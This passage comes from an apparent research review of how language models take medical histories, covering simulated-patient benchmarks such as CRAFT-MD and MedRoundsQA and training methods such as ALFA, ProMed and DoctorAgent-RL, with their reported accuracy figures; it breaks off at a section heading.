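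A newer model can stay accurate over a long exchange. GPT-5 answered 97.3% of the hardest logic puzzles correctly after gathering facts over nearly five turns on average, so the length of the exchange can't have reduced its accuracy much. But those puzzles have fixed rules and unambiguous replies, which a patient's story lacks.

One possible remedy is to rewrite the conversation as prose before the model uses it. GPT-3.5 did better in MediQ when researchers rewrote its exchanges as paragraphs, and *MedClarify* builds this into its system. After each reply, a separate step condenses the question and answer into a sentence and adds it to the case description. The system's error rate after questioning was 56.5%, close to its 54.3% with complete cases. The version with unscored questions used the same step, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how much the rewriting helped.

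Real replies are also vaguer than those in most of these tests. Someone asked whether a headache came on suddenly may answer "quite quickly, I think". *INFOGATHERER* handles this by assigning part of its belief to the reply and leaving the rest undecided. Marozzo and Liò leave their estimates unchanged when the user can't answer, and don't treat the challenged cause as resolved. In *MedClarify*, the step that updates the case discards replies such as "I am not sure", and the model has instructions not to repeat a question. If the discarded reply was about a red flag, the assistant could finish its history without finding out whether the headache was sudden. It would be safer to ask again in plainer words, such as whether the pain reached its worst within a minute, and to advise urgent assessment if the user still can't say.

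## Testing whole consultations with simulated patients

In a real consultation, an assistant has to decide whether to ask a question, choose one, and use the reply, repeating these steps until it knows enough to give advice. Researchers test these skills together by having a model interview a simulated patient and then checking its diagnosis.

Medical schools run similar exams with actors, but testing many models with actors is too slow. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 10,000 conversations would take about 500 hours of acting and 650 hours of expert marking. With a model playing the patient, the same number took two to three days, plus about 16 hours of expert checks.

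### How an exam case becomes a conversation

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up and some of its test cases. In one case, a 63-year-old man comes to an emergency department tired and confused. He is a heavy smoker and an alcoholic, and his blood sodium is 110 milliequivalents per litre, when it should be at least 135. The correct diagnosis is SIADH, a syndrome in which the body holds on to too much water, diluting its sodium.

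GPT-4o prepared each case by copying it into a form with 24 fields, such as when the symptoms began, past illnesses, medicines, smoking and examination findings. Resident physicians then compared the forms with the original cases, added missing facts and removed invented ones.

Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, plays the patient. It receives the form without the diagnosis, along with a persona, such as an anxious person or someone with little schooling. It is instructed to answer only from the form, to mention nothing the doctor hasn't asked about, and to say it isn't sure when the form has no answer.

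The model under test plays the doctor. It can't see the form, but it gets a short chart note with the examination and test results, including this man's sodium. It is prompted to ask about one topic at a time and to cover the symptoms, red flags, pregnancy, medicines, allergies and past illnesses. It can stop at any point within 20 turns, and must then name a diagnosis. GPT-4o grades the answer, accepting synonyms but rejecting broader categories and lists that don't settle on one diagnosis.

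With this patient, the doctor model spent all 20 turns on symptoms and lifestyle, never followed up on the sodium result and never named a diagnosis, so it got the case wrong. It had the decisive fact from the start, so more questions would probably not have helped. A low score in this kind of test can come from poor questions, poor interpretation or a failure to reach a conclusion.

### Early results from CRAFT-MD

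CRAFT-MD, a test by Johri and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure how much accuracy models lose in conversation. It has 2,000 cases, 1,800 from MedQA and 200 about skin disease. Johri and colleagues instructed the model playing the doctor to ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it was confident of the diagnosis.

With four answer options, GPT-4 was right in 82.0% of cases when it read the vignette and 62.7% when it had to interview the patient. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 46.7%. The table shows the models' accuracy when they had to name the diagnosis without any options. It also shows how often, in a sample of 180 conversations about skin disease, dermatologists judged that a model had obtained the complete relevant history.

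| | Vignette | Conversation | Opening complaint only | Complete history obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 26.4% | 13.3% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.5% | 16.9% | 12.3% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B (version 2) | 22.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.9% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 51% |

GPT-4 was twice as accurate when it asked questions as when it answered from the opening complaint alone, but about half as accurate as when it was given the vignette. Llama 2 obtained a complete history much more often than GPT-3.5 but was still less accurate, presumably because it had less medical knowledge for interpreting it.

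The models also had trouble judging when to stop. The dermatologists thought GPT-4 had gathered facts that pointed to a single most likely diagnosis in only 53% of its sampled conversations. The figure for the other three models was between 11% and 36%.

Johri and colleagues then condensed each conversation into a paragraph and asked for the diagnosis again. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.7% to 66.9% with answer options, but only from 26.4% to 27.2% without them, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. So rewriting a conversation as prose, which helped GPT-3.5 in MediQ, may help much less when a model has to come up with the diagnosis without options.

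Another early test, AgentClinic (2024), had a doctor model interview a simulated patient in each of 457 cases. Mohamed and colleagues point out that AgentClinic and similar tests didn't give the same case to different kinds of patient, so they couldn't separate the effect of how a patient talks from the difficulty of the illness.

### What models lose in conversation

MedRoundsQA, released in September 2026, contains 1,387 diagnostic cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, Mohamed and colleagues gave 15 models the full record without the diagnosis, and separately had them interview a simulated patient. Neither version offered answer options, which matters because removing the options from the original questions had already lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points.

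All 15 models did worse in conversation, by 13 to 39 points. The table shows seven of them. "Record elicited" is the average share of the filled-in fields that the model uncovered by asking questions.

| | Full record | Conversation | Record elicited | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% | 13.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.3% | 36.4% | 11.6% | 10.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% | 10.2 |
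| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10.2% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 25.7% | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30.0% | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 24.0% | 11.3 |

Phi-4 has the smallest drop of the 15, but mainly because it did so poorly with the full record.

The models elicited between 10% and 37% of the record. A good clinician wouldn't aim for 100%, since some fields are irrelevant to the diagnosis and the doctor model can already see the examination findings. Models that elicited more of the record did not reliably make better diagnoses. Kimi K2.5 elicited 14% and had the highest accuracy in conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 elicited 30% and was much less accurate. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the share elicited and accuracy was about −0.14, close to zero. The models also differ in medical knowledge, so a given model might still gain from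 asking more.

Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, although the questions stayed on topic. Mohamed and colleagues found that most later questions were of the same unhelpful kind as the earlier ones, and that only HuatuoGPT-o1 gained much from extra turns.

Reviewers read 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out what went wrong. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive, such as whether someone with possible heart failure gets breathless lying flat. In 40%, it hedged or recommended a general work-up even though it had enough evidence for a diagnosis. Its diagnosis was too broad in 13%, and it gave no usable diagnosis in 9%. Some consultations had more than one of these problems.

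Some of the hedging may be reasonable outside a test. The grader would mark "appendicitis or gastroenteritis" as wrong, but the same answer would be useful to someone at home if it led them to get checked. Answers from the full record were graded by the same rule, so the rule can explain the drop only if models hedged more after a conversation.

Mohamed and colleagues also had three resident physicians interview the simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The physicians got 48% right in an average of 7.3 turns, while five models averaged 27% in 12.3 turns. Fewer questions can evidently be enough if they are the right ones. The five models did not include Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, so the gap between physicians and the best models is probably smaller.

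All of these results show how well a model takes a history when instructed to. They don't show whether it would ask anything if a user simply typed "I'm tired and confused", so an assistant could do well in MedRoundsQA and still answer most people immediately.

### How the patient talks

Mohamed and colleagues also repeated the cases with different patient personas. Accuracy was about 7 to 8 points higher for the most educated patient than for the least educated. It was lower when the patient spoke broken English, and lower for manual workers than for professionals. The patient's mood made less difference.

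In one case of heart failure, a patient with little education talked about eating too much salt, and the doctor model suggested stomach and bowel problems. A better-educated version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling. The model then asked about breathlessness when lying flat and got the diagnosis right.

This example also shows a problem with the comparison, because the two versions of the patient had the same record but mentioned different facts. The persona instructions encourage this. The most educated patient is a health professional who uses precise terms and may suggest diagnoses, while the least educated may use the wrong medical words and, in a sample reply, can't say when the pain began. So some of the gap comes from how much the patient reveals, not just how they phrase it. That may well be realistic, but the personas are guesses about how people with different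 levels of education talk, and nobody checked them against real patients.

### Separating the questions from the diagnosis

A model's own diagnosis is an unreliable measure of its history-taking, because it can guess correctly from a poor history or misread a good one. *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measures history-taking separately. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who trained models to ask about ambiguous questions.) It gives every model's finished conversation to the same reader, a copy of DeepSeek-V3 with fixed instructions, and scores the diagnosis that reader writes. Any differences between models should then come from the histories they took.

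The test, released in July 2026, has 170 cases in Chinese, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the eight models on the online cases.

| | Model's own diagnosis | Shared reader's diagnosis | Coverage of expected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.9 | 35.5 | 52.4 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 34.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.6 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
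| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 20.8 | 39.5 | 46.9 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 14.5 | 33.5 | 44.2 |

The shared reader changed the ranking. GPT-5.4 ranked third of the eight models when judged on its own diagnoses, but sixth when the shared reader used its histories. The order of the two models reversed in 36% of pairwise comparisons on the online cases and 18% on the hospital cases. Every model scored higher with the shared reader, by 2.2 to 19.0 points.

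The differences between models also shrank. Seven of the eight, excluding the one Zhang and colleagues had trained for this task, scored between 14.5 and 32.4 on the online cases when they made their own diagnoses, and between 33.5 and 39.8 when the shared reader made them. Most of the gap between these seven came from how well they interpreted a history rather than how well they took one. The shared reader may also hide some differences in history-taking, because it can guess a likely diagnosis from a history with few details.

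To score the questions themselves, 15 medical annotators listed the most important things to ask in each case, usually about eight. Facts that the simulated patient volunteered don't count. Suppose the list has eight items and the patient volunteers one, leaving seven. If the model asks ten questions and five of them match remaining items, the other five match nothing and the model has missed two items. Its F1 score is (2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 5 + 2) = 0.59, close to GPT-5.4's score on the hospital cases.

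Within individual cases, coverage of the expected questions correlated only weakly with whether the shared reader reached the right diagnosis (0.15 for the hospital cases and 0.10 for the online ones). The reader could reach the right diagnosis from one striking clue, or miss it despite a thorough history. A test of history taking should therefore report both question coverage and diagnostic accuracy.

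The choice of reader also affects the results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the top three models on the online cases kept their places in the overall ranking, but Qwen3-32B fell from fourth to sixth. This method also can't replace a test of the whole system, because a patient gets the assistant's own diagnosis, not the shared reader's.

### Real records and complete consultations

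Real hospital records are long, messy and incomplete, unlike exam questions, whose writers choose the facts carefully. For *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) created simulated patients from the critical care records of 437 adults. More than half of the facts about these patients came from clinicians' free-text notes. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, and scored every consultation on eight aspects, each out of 5. An automated evaluator took points off for specific failures, such as repeating a question or leaving out past illnesses.

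The models scored between 4.43 and 4.99 for questioning skill but only 2.08 to 3.02 for covering the necessary information. GPT-5.5 scored highest for questioning and almost never repeated itself, but it scored only 2.48 for coverage and failed to ask properly about past illnesses in 93% of consultations. A conversation can evidently look competent to a reader while leaving out much of the history.

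When the patient gave an unclear answer, the models usually moved on without trying to clarify it. Each model made this mistake in 90% to 99% of consultations.

Even so, the evaluator judged that roughly 300 of the 442 consultations with each model had produced enough information for a diagnosis. In 190 cases, all 12 models' consultations had done so. The models' diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher on these cases than overall, but the highest, GPT-5.5's, was still only 3.81 out of 5. Medication safety scores hardly changed. This again suggests that missing information explains only part of the errors, although the 190 cases may also have been easier.

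The same broad pattern appeared in two other groups, of 119 and 67 patients. Coverage was lowest for the group drawn from psychological counselling records, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.44. The models could ask a limited number of questions, and critical care patients tend to have long medical histories, so the 93% for past illnesses may be higher than it would be for someone with an ordinary headache.

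*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the test beyond the diagnosis to the treatment plan and the patient's follow-up questions. It splits each case into single facts, such as "fever for 3 days" or "no chest pain". For each diagnosis, it defines a minimum set of up to 12 facts that a doctor would normally use to support or rule out that diagnosis. The sets come from patterns in past cases and from guidelines, and clinicians check them.

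A model scores well for history taking if it obtains the minimum set quickly and asks few unnecessary questions. The order of its questions also affects the score. Qiao and colleagues grouped the questions in 35,792 real online consultations into 100 types, and treated one type as belonging before another if doctors had asked them in that order at least 80% of the time. This rewards a model for behaving like the doctors in those consultations, who may have been in a hurry.

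The treatment stage checks the proposed medicines against the patient's other conditions and medicines, using rules that clinicians have reviewed. In the headache example, a model might correctly diagnose a tension headache but recommend ibuprofen without asking about pregnancy. It would do well on diagnosis but lose points for missing the pregnancy and recommending an unsafe medicine. The user might then mention that she is pregnant, and the last stage would test whether the model changed its advice.

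Qiao and colleagues tested 19 models and found that in many consultations the model reached the correct diagnosis but questioned the patient incompletely or inefficiently, or recommended unsuitable medicines. The models were generally weakest at follow-up questions. A chat assistant especially needs to be able to revise its advice, because some users mention the important fact late.

### How much a simulated patient resembles a real one

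Simulated patients are in some ways easier to interview than people. Dermatologists who reviewed the 180 CRAFT-MD conversations found that the patient almost always answered accurately if the vignette contained the answer. Its replies were relevant and complete 94% of the time, and most of the incomplete ones came after the model had asked several things at once. The patient in MedRoundsQA replies in two to six sentences and may add details that seem directly relevant, so one question can bring out several facts. Neither patient ignores questions or gives up halfway, as real users do. These differences probably make models look better than they would with real people.

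Other flaws make models look worse. If the doctor model in MedRoundsQA asks about a fever and the form doesn't mention one, the simulated patient is told to say "I am not sure about that". A real patient would usually say no, which would help to rule out an infection. MediQ has the same weakness. Mohamed and colleagues had compared three candidates for the patient role partly by whether they said no in this situation, so the final instructions in MedRoundsQA conflict with their own test. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that their patient was sometimes unreliable when questions went beyond the vignette, which may have lowered the models' scores. In MedConsultBench, the patient deflects any question that doesn't fit one of the 100 types.

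Mohamed and colleagues ran 100 cases with three different models playing the patient. GPT-4o, as the doctor, got 30% right with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on which model plays the patient. But all three worked from the same instructions and records, so they would share the same flaws. Simulated users have also failed to predict the mistakes that happen with real users.

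They also argue that the low scores reflect the models' own weaknesses, because physicians did much better with the same simulated patient. This is a fair point, but the physicians still missed about half of the cases, and nobody tested them with the full records. In CRAFT-MD, dermatologists got 87% of the skin vignettes right without answer options, but they didn't interview the simulated patient. Neither study measured how much accuracy doctors would lose in the same conversation, so it is hard to know how much of the models' drop in accuracy was caused by the test itself.

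### Exam cases, graders and older models

Many of the cases are also unlike the problems people bring to a chat assistant. In CRAFT-MD's worked example, a man in intensive care has a blistering rash after bowel surgery, sepsis and respiratory failure. The simulated patient chats about the rash, saying that it "just popped up suddenly", and the model correctly diagnoses a sweat rash. A real patient in that condition would be too ill to type. Nearly half of the MedRoundsQA cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose published cases tend to be unusual. A model could miss many of these and still be good at finding out whether an ordinary headache needs urgent care.

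Models may also have seen public exam questions during training, which would inflate their scores on the vignettes and make the drop in conversation look larger. Johri and colleagues therefore wrote 100 new skin cases. Accuracy was also lower in conversation on these, so memorisation can't explain the whole drop.

The automated graders are reasonably good at recognising a correct diagnosis. In CRAFT-MD, the grader agreed with medical experts 93% of the time. Mohamed and colleagues tested theirs on 200 conversations that three resident physicians had also graded, and it agreed with the majority of the physicians 88% to 90% of the time. Errors of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models but are unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points.

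Measures of questioning are less reliable. In the main MedRoundsQA results, HuatuoGPT-o1 elicited 37% of the record, more than any other model. In a separate analysis of 300 cases, which counted only facts a model had explicitly asked about, it elicited less than 2% in every category. Mohamed and colleagues describe the second set of figures as a lower bound, but the gap is so large that the exact percentages for any model deserve little weight.

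For AIPatient Arena, five medical experts reviewed each of 120 consultations, and their median satisfaction was above 4.2 out of 5 on every aspect. Niu and colleagues take this as support for the automated scoring. The ratings would be more convincing if the experts had scored the consultations without seeing any automated assessment, because people often accept a plausible score they wouldn't have given themselves.

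Finally, many of the models tested are old or small. CRAFT-MD's were all out of date when its results appeared in 2025. MedRoundsQA includes some models from 2026, such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, but those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are older (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Several others have only about 8 billion parameters. The 13-to-39-point drop may therefore be smaller for the assistants people use now. The evidence that newer models still leave gaps in the history comes mainly from GPT-5.4 in MedDDC-Eval and GPT-5.5 in AIPatient Arena, and neither test compared a model's accuracy in conversation with its accuracy with the full record.

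## Training models to take a history

Most of the models in these tests had no special training in history taking. Researchers have tried to teach this skill by training models on whole consultations, training them to prefer better questions, and scoring their practice consultations with simulated patients.

### Copying whole consultations

If fine-tuning on single replies teaches a model to answer immediately, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on consultations in which the doctor asks questions. Training raises the probability that the model would write each of the doctor's messages, given everything said before it. The patient's messages serve only as context.

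BianQue, a Chinese model from 2023, is an early example. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), Chen and colleagues trained it on multi-turn exchanges between doctors and patients so that it would ask a series of questions. DISC-MedLLM, from the same year, used a set of 400,000 examples that included consultations, single questions and exam items.

A transcript shows what the doctor asked but not why, and training a model to imitate transcripts doesn't penalise useless questions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw the effect of this when they built DoctorAgent-RL, described in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 consultations. The finished system was also trained in practice consultations with simulated patients. A version without that practice took more turns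 but scored 6.5% lower. Feng and colleagues concluded that it had memorised sequences of questions without learning the diagnostic logic behind them.

DialogT, a 2025 method, rewrites exam questions as dialogues and fine-tunes a model on them. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the paper's own method on MedQA cases that showed only the chief complaint. Llama 3.1 8B got 48.3% of the cases right when it answered immediately, 40.1% when a prompt encouraged it to ask questions, and 33.4% after DialogT training. After the training, the model could hold a medical conversation but was worse at diagnosis. Ding and colleagues say that the rewritten dialogues don't target the missing facts. That explanation is plausible, but the result needs some caution because it comes from the developers of a competing method.

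Choosing the dialogues more carefully helped. The same model scored 49.4% after imitating only dialogues that ended in the right answer, and 52.6% when the researchers also searched for the dialogues with the most useful questions.

### Teaching a model which question is better

Preference training can show a model a bad question next to a good one. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ALFA, which breaks down a good question into six attributes. Three apply to any question: it should be clear, focus on a specific piece of missing information, and be something the person can answer. The other three are medical: it should be accurate, relevant to the diagnosis, and free of wording that pushes the conversation towards one diagnosis.

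The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people post health problems and doctors and others reply. Li and colleagues used about 4,500 of them for training. For each question and each attribute, a large Llama model wrote a better version and a worse version, changing only that attribute. Pairing the original and the two new versions with each other gave three pairs each time, or about 80,000 in all. GPT-4o then checked whether the question meant to be better in each pair was better, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% of pairs that failed.

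To illustrate focus, the researchers prefer "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" to "Has anyone in your family been sick?" For the headache message, a similar pair might be "Did the pain reach its worst within a minute?" and "Has the pain changed at all?" Training with DPO raises the probability of the first question relative to the second. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each attribute, including focus, and then averaged the copies' weights.

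They tested the trained model in MediQ, on 302 multiple-choice questions built from the same forum. The trained model wrote the history-taking questions, and a separate, untrained model made the diagnosis. The table shows diagnostic accuracy for question-writing models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Training of the question writer | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.5% |
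| Imitating the forum's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Comparing better and worse questions, without attributes | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ALFA | 87.8% | 88.1% |

The paper's headline result is a 56.6% reduction in diagnostic errors for the larger model, whose error rate fell from 27.5% to 11.9%. Most of that improvement came from imitation. ALFA added a further three percentage points, or nine questions out of 302, but it added almost nine points for the smaller model.

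Imitation did much better here than in the DialogT comparison. One likely reason is that people had asked these questions about real problems. Another is that a separate model made the diagnosis, and training the question writer couldn't damage that model.

The questions that judges liked best did not lead to the best diagnoses. GPT-4o preferred the questions from a version of ALFA trained with proximal policy optimisation to the untrained model's 98% of the time, and medical annotators also strongly favoured them, but diagnostic accuracy with this version was only 84.4%. Its questions ranked top in the case of a man who woke drenched in sweat while taking sertraline and lisdexamfetamine, which can both cause sweating. They covered what the sweating felt like and whether it affected his whole body, but not whether it had got worse since he started the drugs.

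Li and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their test. The simulated patient knows only what the forum user told a human questioner, so a better question may get no answer.

ALFA also doesn't teach a model when to ask. In every version, an untrained Llama model decided whether to continue the interview, so the results are only about choosing which question to ask.

### Scoring a whole consultation

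Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to stop asking questions as well as what to ask. The model interviews the same simulated patient several times, typically four or eight, and each conversation receives a reward. Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the model's messages more likely if their conversation's reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below.

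A reward that depends only on the final diagnosis can't show which question helped. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, therefore tested one with three parts:

R = U − 0.03n + λ × (H at the start − H at the end)

U is the value of the final advice, given the patient's true condition, and n is the number of questions. H is the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about how serious the condition is, and λ sets how much reducing that uncertainty adds to the reward. The researchers credit each question separately, but the credits add up to the difference shown.

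Suppose 2% of people who send the headache message have a bleed around the brain, and everyone else should treat the headache at home. Right advice is worth 1, wrong advice is worth 0, and λ is 1. In one conversation, the assistant recommends paracetamol immediately, while in the other it first asks about sudden onset and a stiff neck, then bases its advice on the answers. Each question has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the two answers are independent. These values are illustrative, apart from the 0.03 per question. The patient with a harmless headache answers no to both questions, and the patient with a bleed answers yes to both.

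| | Harmless, answers at once | Harmless, asks twice | Bleed, answers at once | Bleed, asks twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the advice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Charge for questions | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| **Reward without the credit** | **1.00** | **0.94** | **0.00** | **0.94** |
| Credit for reduced uncertainty | 0.00 | +0.14 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| **Full reward** | **1.00** | **1.08** | **0.00** | **0.13** |

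Without the credit, the model learns to stop asking. Only two of every 100 senders have a bleed, so answering immediately gets an average reward of 0.98, while asking twice gets at most 0.94. Asking gets the higher reward if a missed bleed is penalized heavily. With a value of −10 instead of 0, the average for answering immediately falls to 0.78.

The credit makes asking the better choice for both patients, but the model loses 0.81 on the second because two yes answers raise the chance of a bleed from 2% to 62%, leaving the model less certain than it was at the start. A conversation that sent this patient to hospital without asking anything would earn 1.00. Further questions that confirmed the bleed would restore the credit, but a formula like this can penalize the first question that uncovers an emergency.

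It does have one advantage over ranking questions by how much they reveal about the diagnosis. Asking whether the pain feels like a tight band earns no reward here, because the answer doesn't help determine how serious the headache is.

### Stopping too early and asking too much

Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, on simulated cases of prescription refills, acute chest and abdominal pain, and blood thinner dosing. They wrote the rules of each simulation, so they could calculate the best sequence of questions and compare it with what the model did.

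When the reward counted only the outcome and a penalty for asking questions, the average score often rose while the questioning got worse. Models stopped after one question, or chose a moderate action that suited most patients but failed the few with emergencies. In one case of abdominal pain, the best strategy was to collect four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the model trained on outcomes made its decision after one.

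Adding the credit improved the average results for chest and abdominal pain across three training runs, and it prevented a collapse on high-risk cases that had occurred without it. But the right amount of credit varied between tasks, and too much led to needless questions in the dosing task. Another version trained asking and deciding separately. At its best it handled high-risk cases well, but it asked too much about minor ones and collected eight findings in the abdominal case.

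Reinforcement learning could also damage a model that had already learned by imitation to ask careful questions. Average reward rose because the model asked fewer questions, but its performance on high-risk patients fell.

The evidence about emergencies is limited because the main test set for chest and abdominal pain had only two high-risk cases among 60. The model also picked findings from a list instead of talking to anyone. But the early stopping would be expected from the arithmetic, and any developer who penalizes a model for asking questions should check for it.

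### Questions asked for the reward

DoctorAgent-RL instead gives the model an incentive to ask questions. Feng and colleagues award up to 5 points for the diagnosis and up to 5 for the recommended treatment, based on how many words match the reference answer. The model also gains 1 point for every question the simulated patient answers and loses 2 for every question the patient refuses. They also reward the model for following the interview rules.

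Ten answered questions therefore add as much reward as a perfect diagnosis and treatment plan. If the patient answers, a question about yesterday's lunch adds the same point as one about whether the symptoms began suddenly. The finished system took a relatively high number of turns. Feng and colleagues argue that every turn served the diagnosis, which may be true, but this reward would encourage long interviews either way. In their tests, extra turns helped less as the turn limit rose.

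Matching words is also a crude way to score a diagnosis. If the right answer is "tension headache", "cluster headache" earns half the points, although it is a different illness with a different treatment.

Ding and colleagues give credit only for questions that bring in new facts, and more credit for facts that matter. The reward for a whole conversation in ProMed's reinforcement learning stage is:

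R = 4 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 2 × (weighted share of the patient's facts that the questions uncovered)

The weights come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. The program adds the patient's facts one at a time, in many orders, and records how much each one raises the model's probability of the right answer. A fact's weight is the average increase across these orders. This matters when facts are informative mainly in combination, such as a raised white cell count and tenderness in the lower right abdomen in appendicitis. When the researchers added irrelevant facts such as the patient's zodiac sign, the top-ranked fact was a medical one in 96% of cases, compared with 80% for a simpler method that scored each fact separately.

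A model that answers correctly without asking any questions earns 4, and one that uncovers everything but answers wrongly earns 2, so a model can't do well by asking alone. The program also divides the reward among the model's messages, so a question that uncovers nothing gets no share of the credit for a right answer. The program doesn't penalize length.

### Checklists and the habits of simulated patients

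A developer can also build the questions into the instructions. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) tells its doctor model to cover the chief complaint, the details of the symptom, past illnesses, medicines and allergies, surgery, family history and social history, roughly in that order. The model should stop when it has covered the required topics or the patient can't answer. Someone with an ordinary headache could face questions about relatives and past operations before getting any advice. The model must also not return to a topic after the patient says "I don't know", even if the topic is a red flag.

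Ding and colleagues tested a similar checklist, based on a standard framework for teaching medical interviews. It raised the untrained Llama model's accuracy on MedQA from 40.1% to 47.1%, but also increased the number of questions per case from 4.0 to 5.7. It lowered the trained model's accuracy from 57.5% to 52.4% on MedQA and from 59.3% to 52.8% on a set of Chinese exam cases. A fixed order seems to help a model that hasn't been trained to choose its questions, but to interfere with the choices of a trained model. However, a checklist is meant to make sure that nobody forgets a rare and dangerous cause, and accuracy on exam cases is a poor measure of that.

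A model can also adapt to the simulated patient instead of learning to question people. In DoctorAgent-RL's training data, the program adds symptoms to each patient's record based on the diagnosis. This makes the records more complete, but it could teach the model to expect textbook patients. The 2-point penalty discourages questions that the simulated patient won't answer, even if a person could answer them easily. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient can't fully reproduce people's emotions or inconsistent descriptions.

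ProMed provides the best check on this. Ding and colleagues trained its model with one language model playing the patient, then replaced that patient with three others, including GPT-5. Accuracy on MedQA stayed between 55.6% and 57.2%, and was 58.2% when the patients had varied personalities. The model evidently hadn't learned tricks that worked on only one patient model. But all the patients answered from the same kind of fact list, so the test can't rule out habits that work on fact lists but not on people.

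### What the training added

ProMed offers the fullest comparison of methods on the same underlying model. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The model starts with the chief complaint in the MedQA cases and with about half of the facts in the Chinese cases, which come from an exam collection called CMB.

| | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Prompted to ask | 40.1% | 44.5% |
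| Best result from any prompting method that asks | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Imitates selected dialogues | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| Also practises, with a reward for the answer only | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Also practises, with the full reward | 55.6% | 59.3% |

Rewarding useful questions added about eight points on the Chinese cases and one point on MedQA, though the MedQA gain could be chance. Ding and colleagues report an average improvement of 54% over answering immediately, across three models. The smallest model's gain on the Chinese cases, from 19.3% to 52.0%, inflates that average. For the model in the table, the relative improvements were 15% and 35%.

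### Whether the skill carries over

Training on one set of exam cases didn't always help with the other. The version of ProMed trained on Chinese cases scored 57.5% on MedQA, slightly better than the version trained on MedQA itself. But the version trained on MedQA scored 45.5% on the Chinese cases, only one point above the untrained model. When the model was trained only to imitate MedQA dialogues, it scored 41.4% on the Chinese cases, which was worse than with no training.

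Ding and colleagues also tested the model trained on Chinese cases on general questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 79.5% of the ambiguous questions, up from 60.2% before training, but answered only 34.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 48.1%. They describe this as a cautious strategy that suits medicine. A chat assistant would soon annoy people, though, if it questioned two-thirds of users who had already given enough information. The training seems to have increased how often the model asks, rather than improved its judgement about when to ask. CollabLLM's training had a similar side effect.

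Results on HealthBench are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the benchmark covers much more than asking questions. DoctorAgent-RL scored 22.3%, the highest of the small open models in Feng and colleagues' comparison, though far below o3's 60%. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a patient simulator and automatically written scoring criteria. The model was one of only two at the time to score above 32 on HealthBench Hard.

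Baichuan-M2 did less well in MedDDC-Eval's online cases, where its questioning was no better than that of a general model of the same size. Its training may be one reason. According to a table in *ResidencyRL* (2026), Baichuan-M2 trained on fragments of dialogue, whereas DoctorAgent-RL practised on consultations of up to about ten turns.

Its successor may do better. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes training the model on the interview as well as the medical decision, and reports strong results on a test modelled on medical schools' practical exams. The paper still lists rare high-risk errors as an unsolved problem.

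Feng and colleagues also tested DoctorAgent-RL with 20 real patients, aged from their 20s to their 80s, who consulted it online about their own conditions. Its diagnosis exactly matched the reference for 14 of them (70%), but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The study describes no comparison group, so it can't show whether the trained questioning worked better than an ordinary model would have. The evaluations of ProMed and ALFA used only simulated patients.

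Like MedRoundsQA, these experiments tell the model to act as a doctor conducting an interview, so the results don't show whether it would question someone who sends an ordinary chat message. A simple test would be to send the trained model short messages like those people type, without the doctor instructions, and count how often it asks for a fact that matters.

### Training compared with prompting

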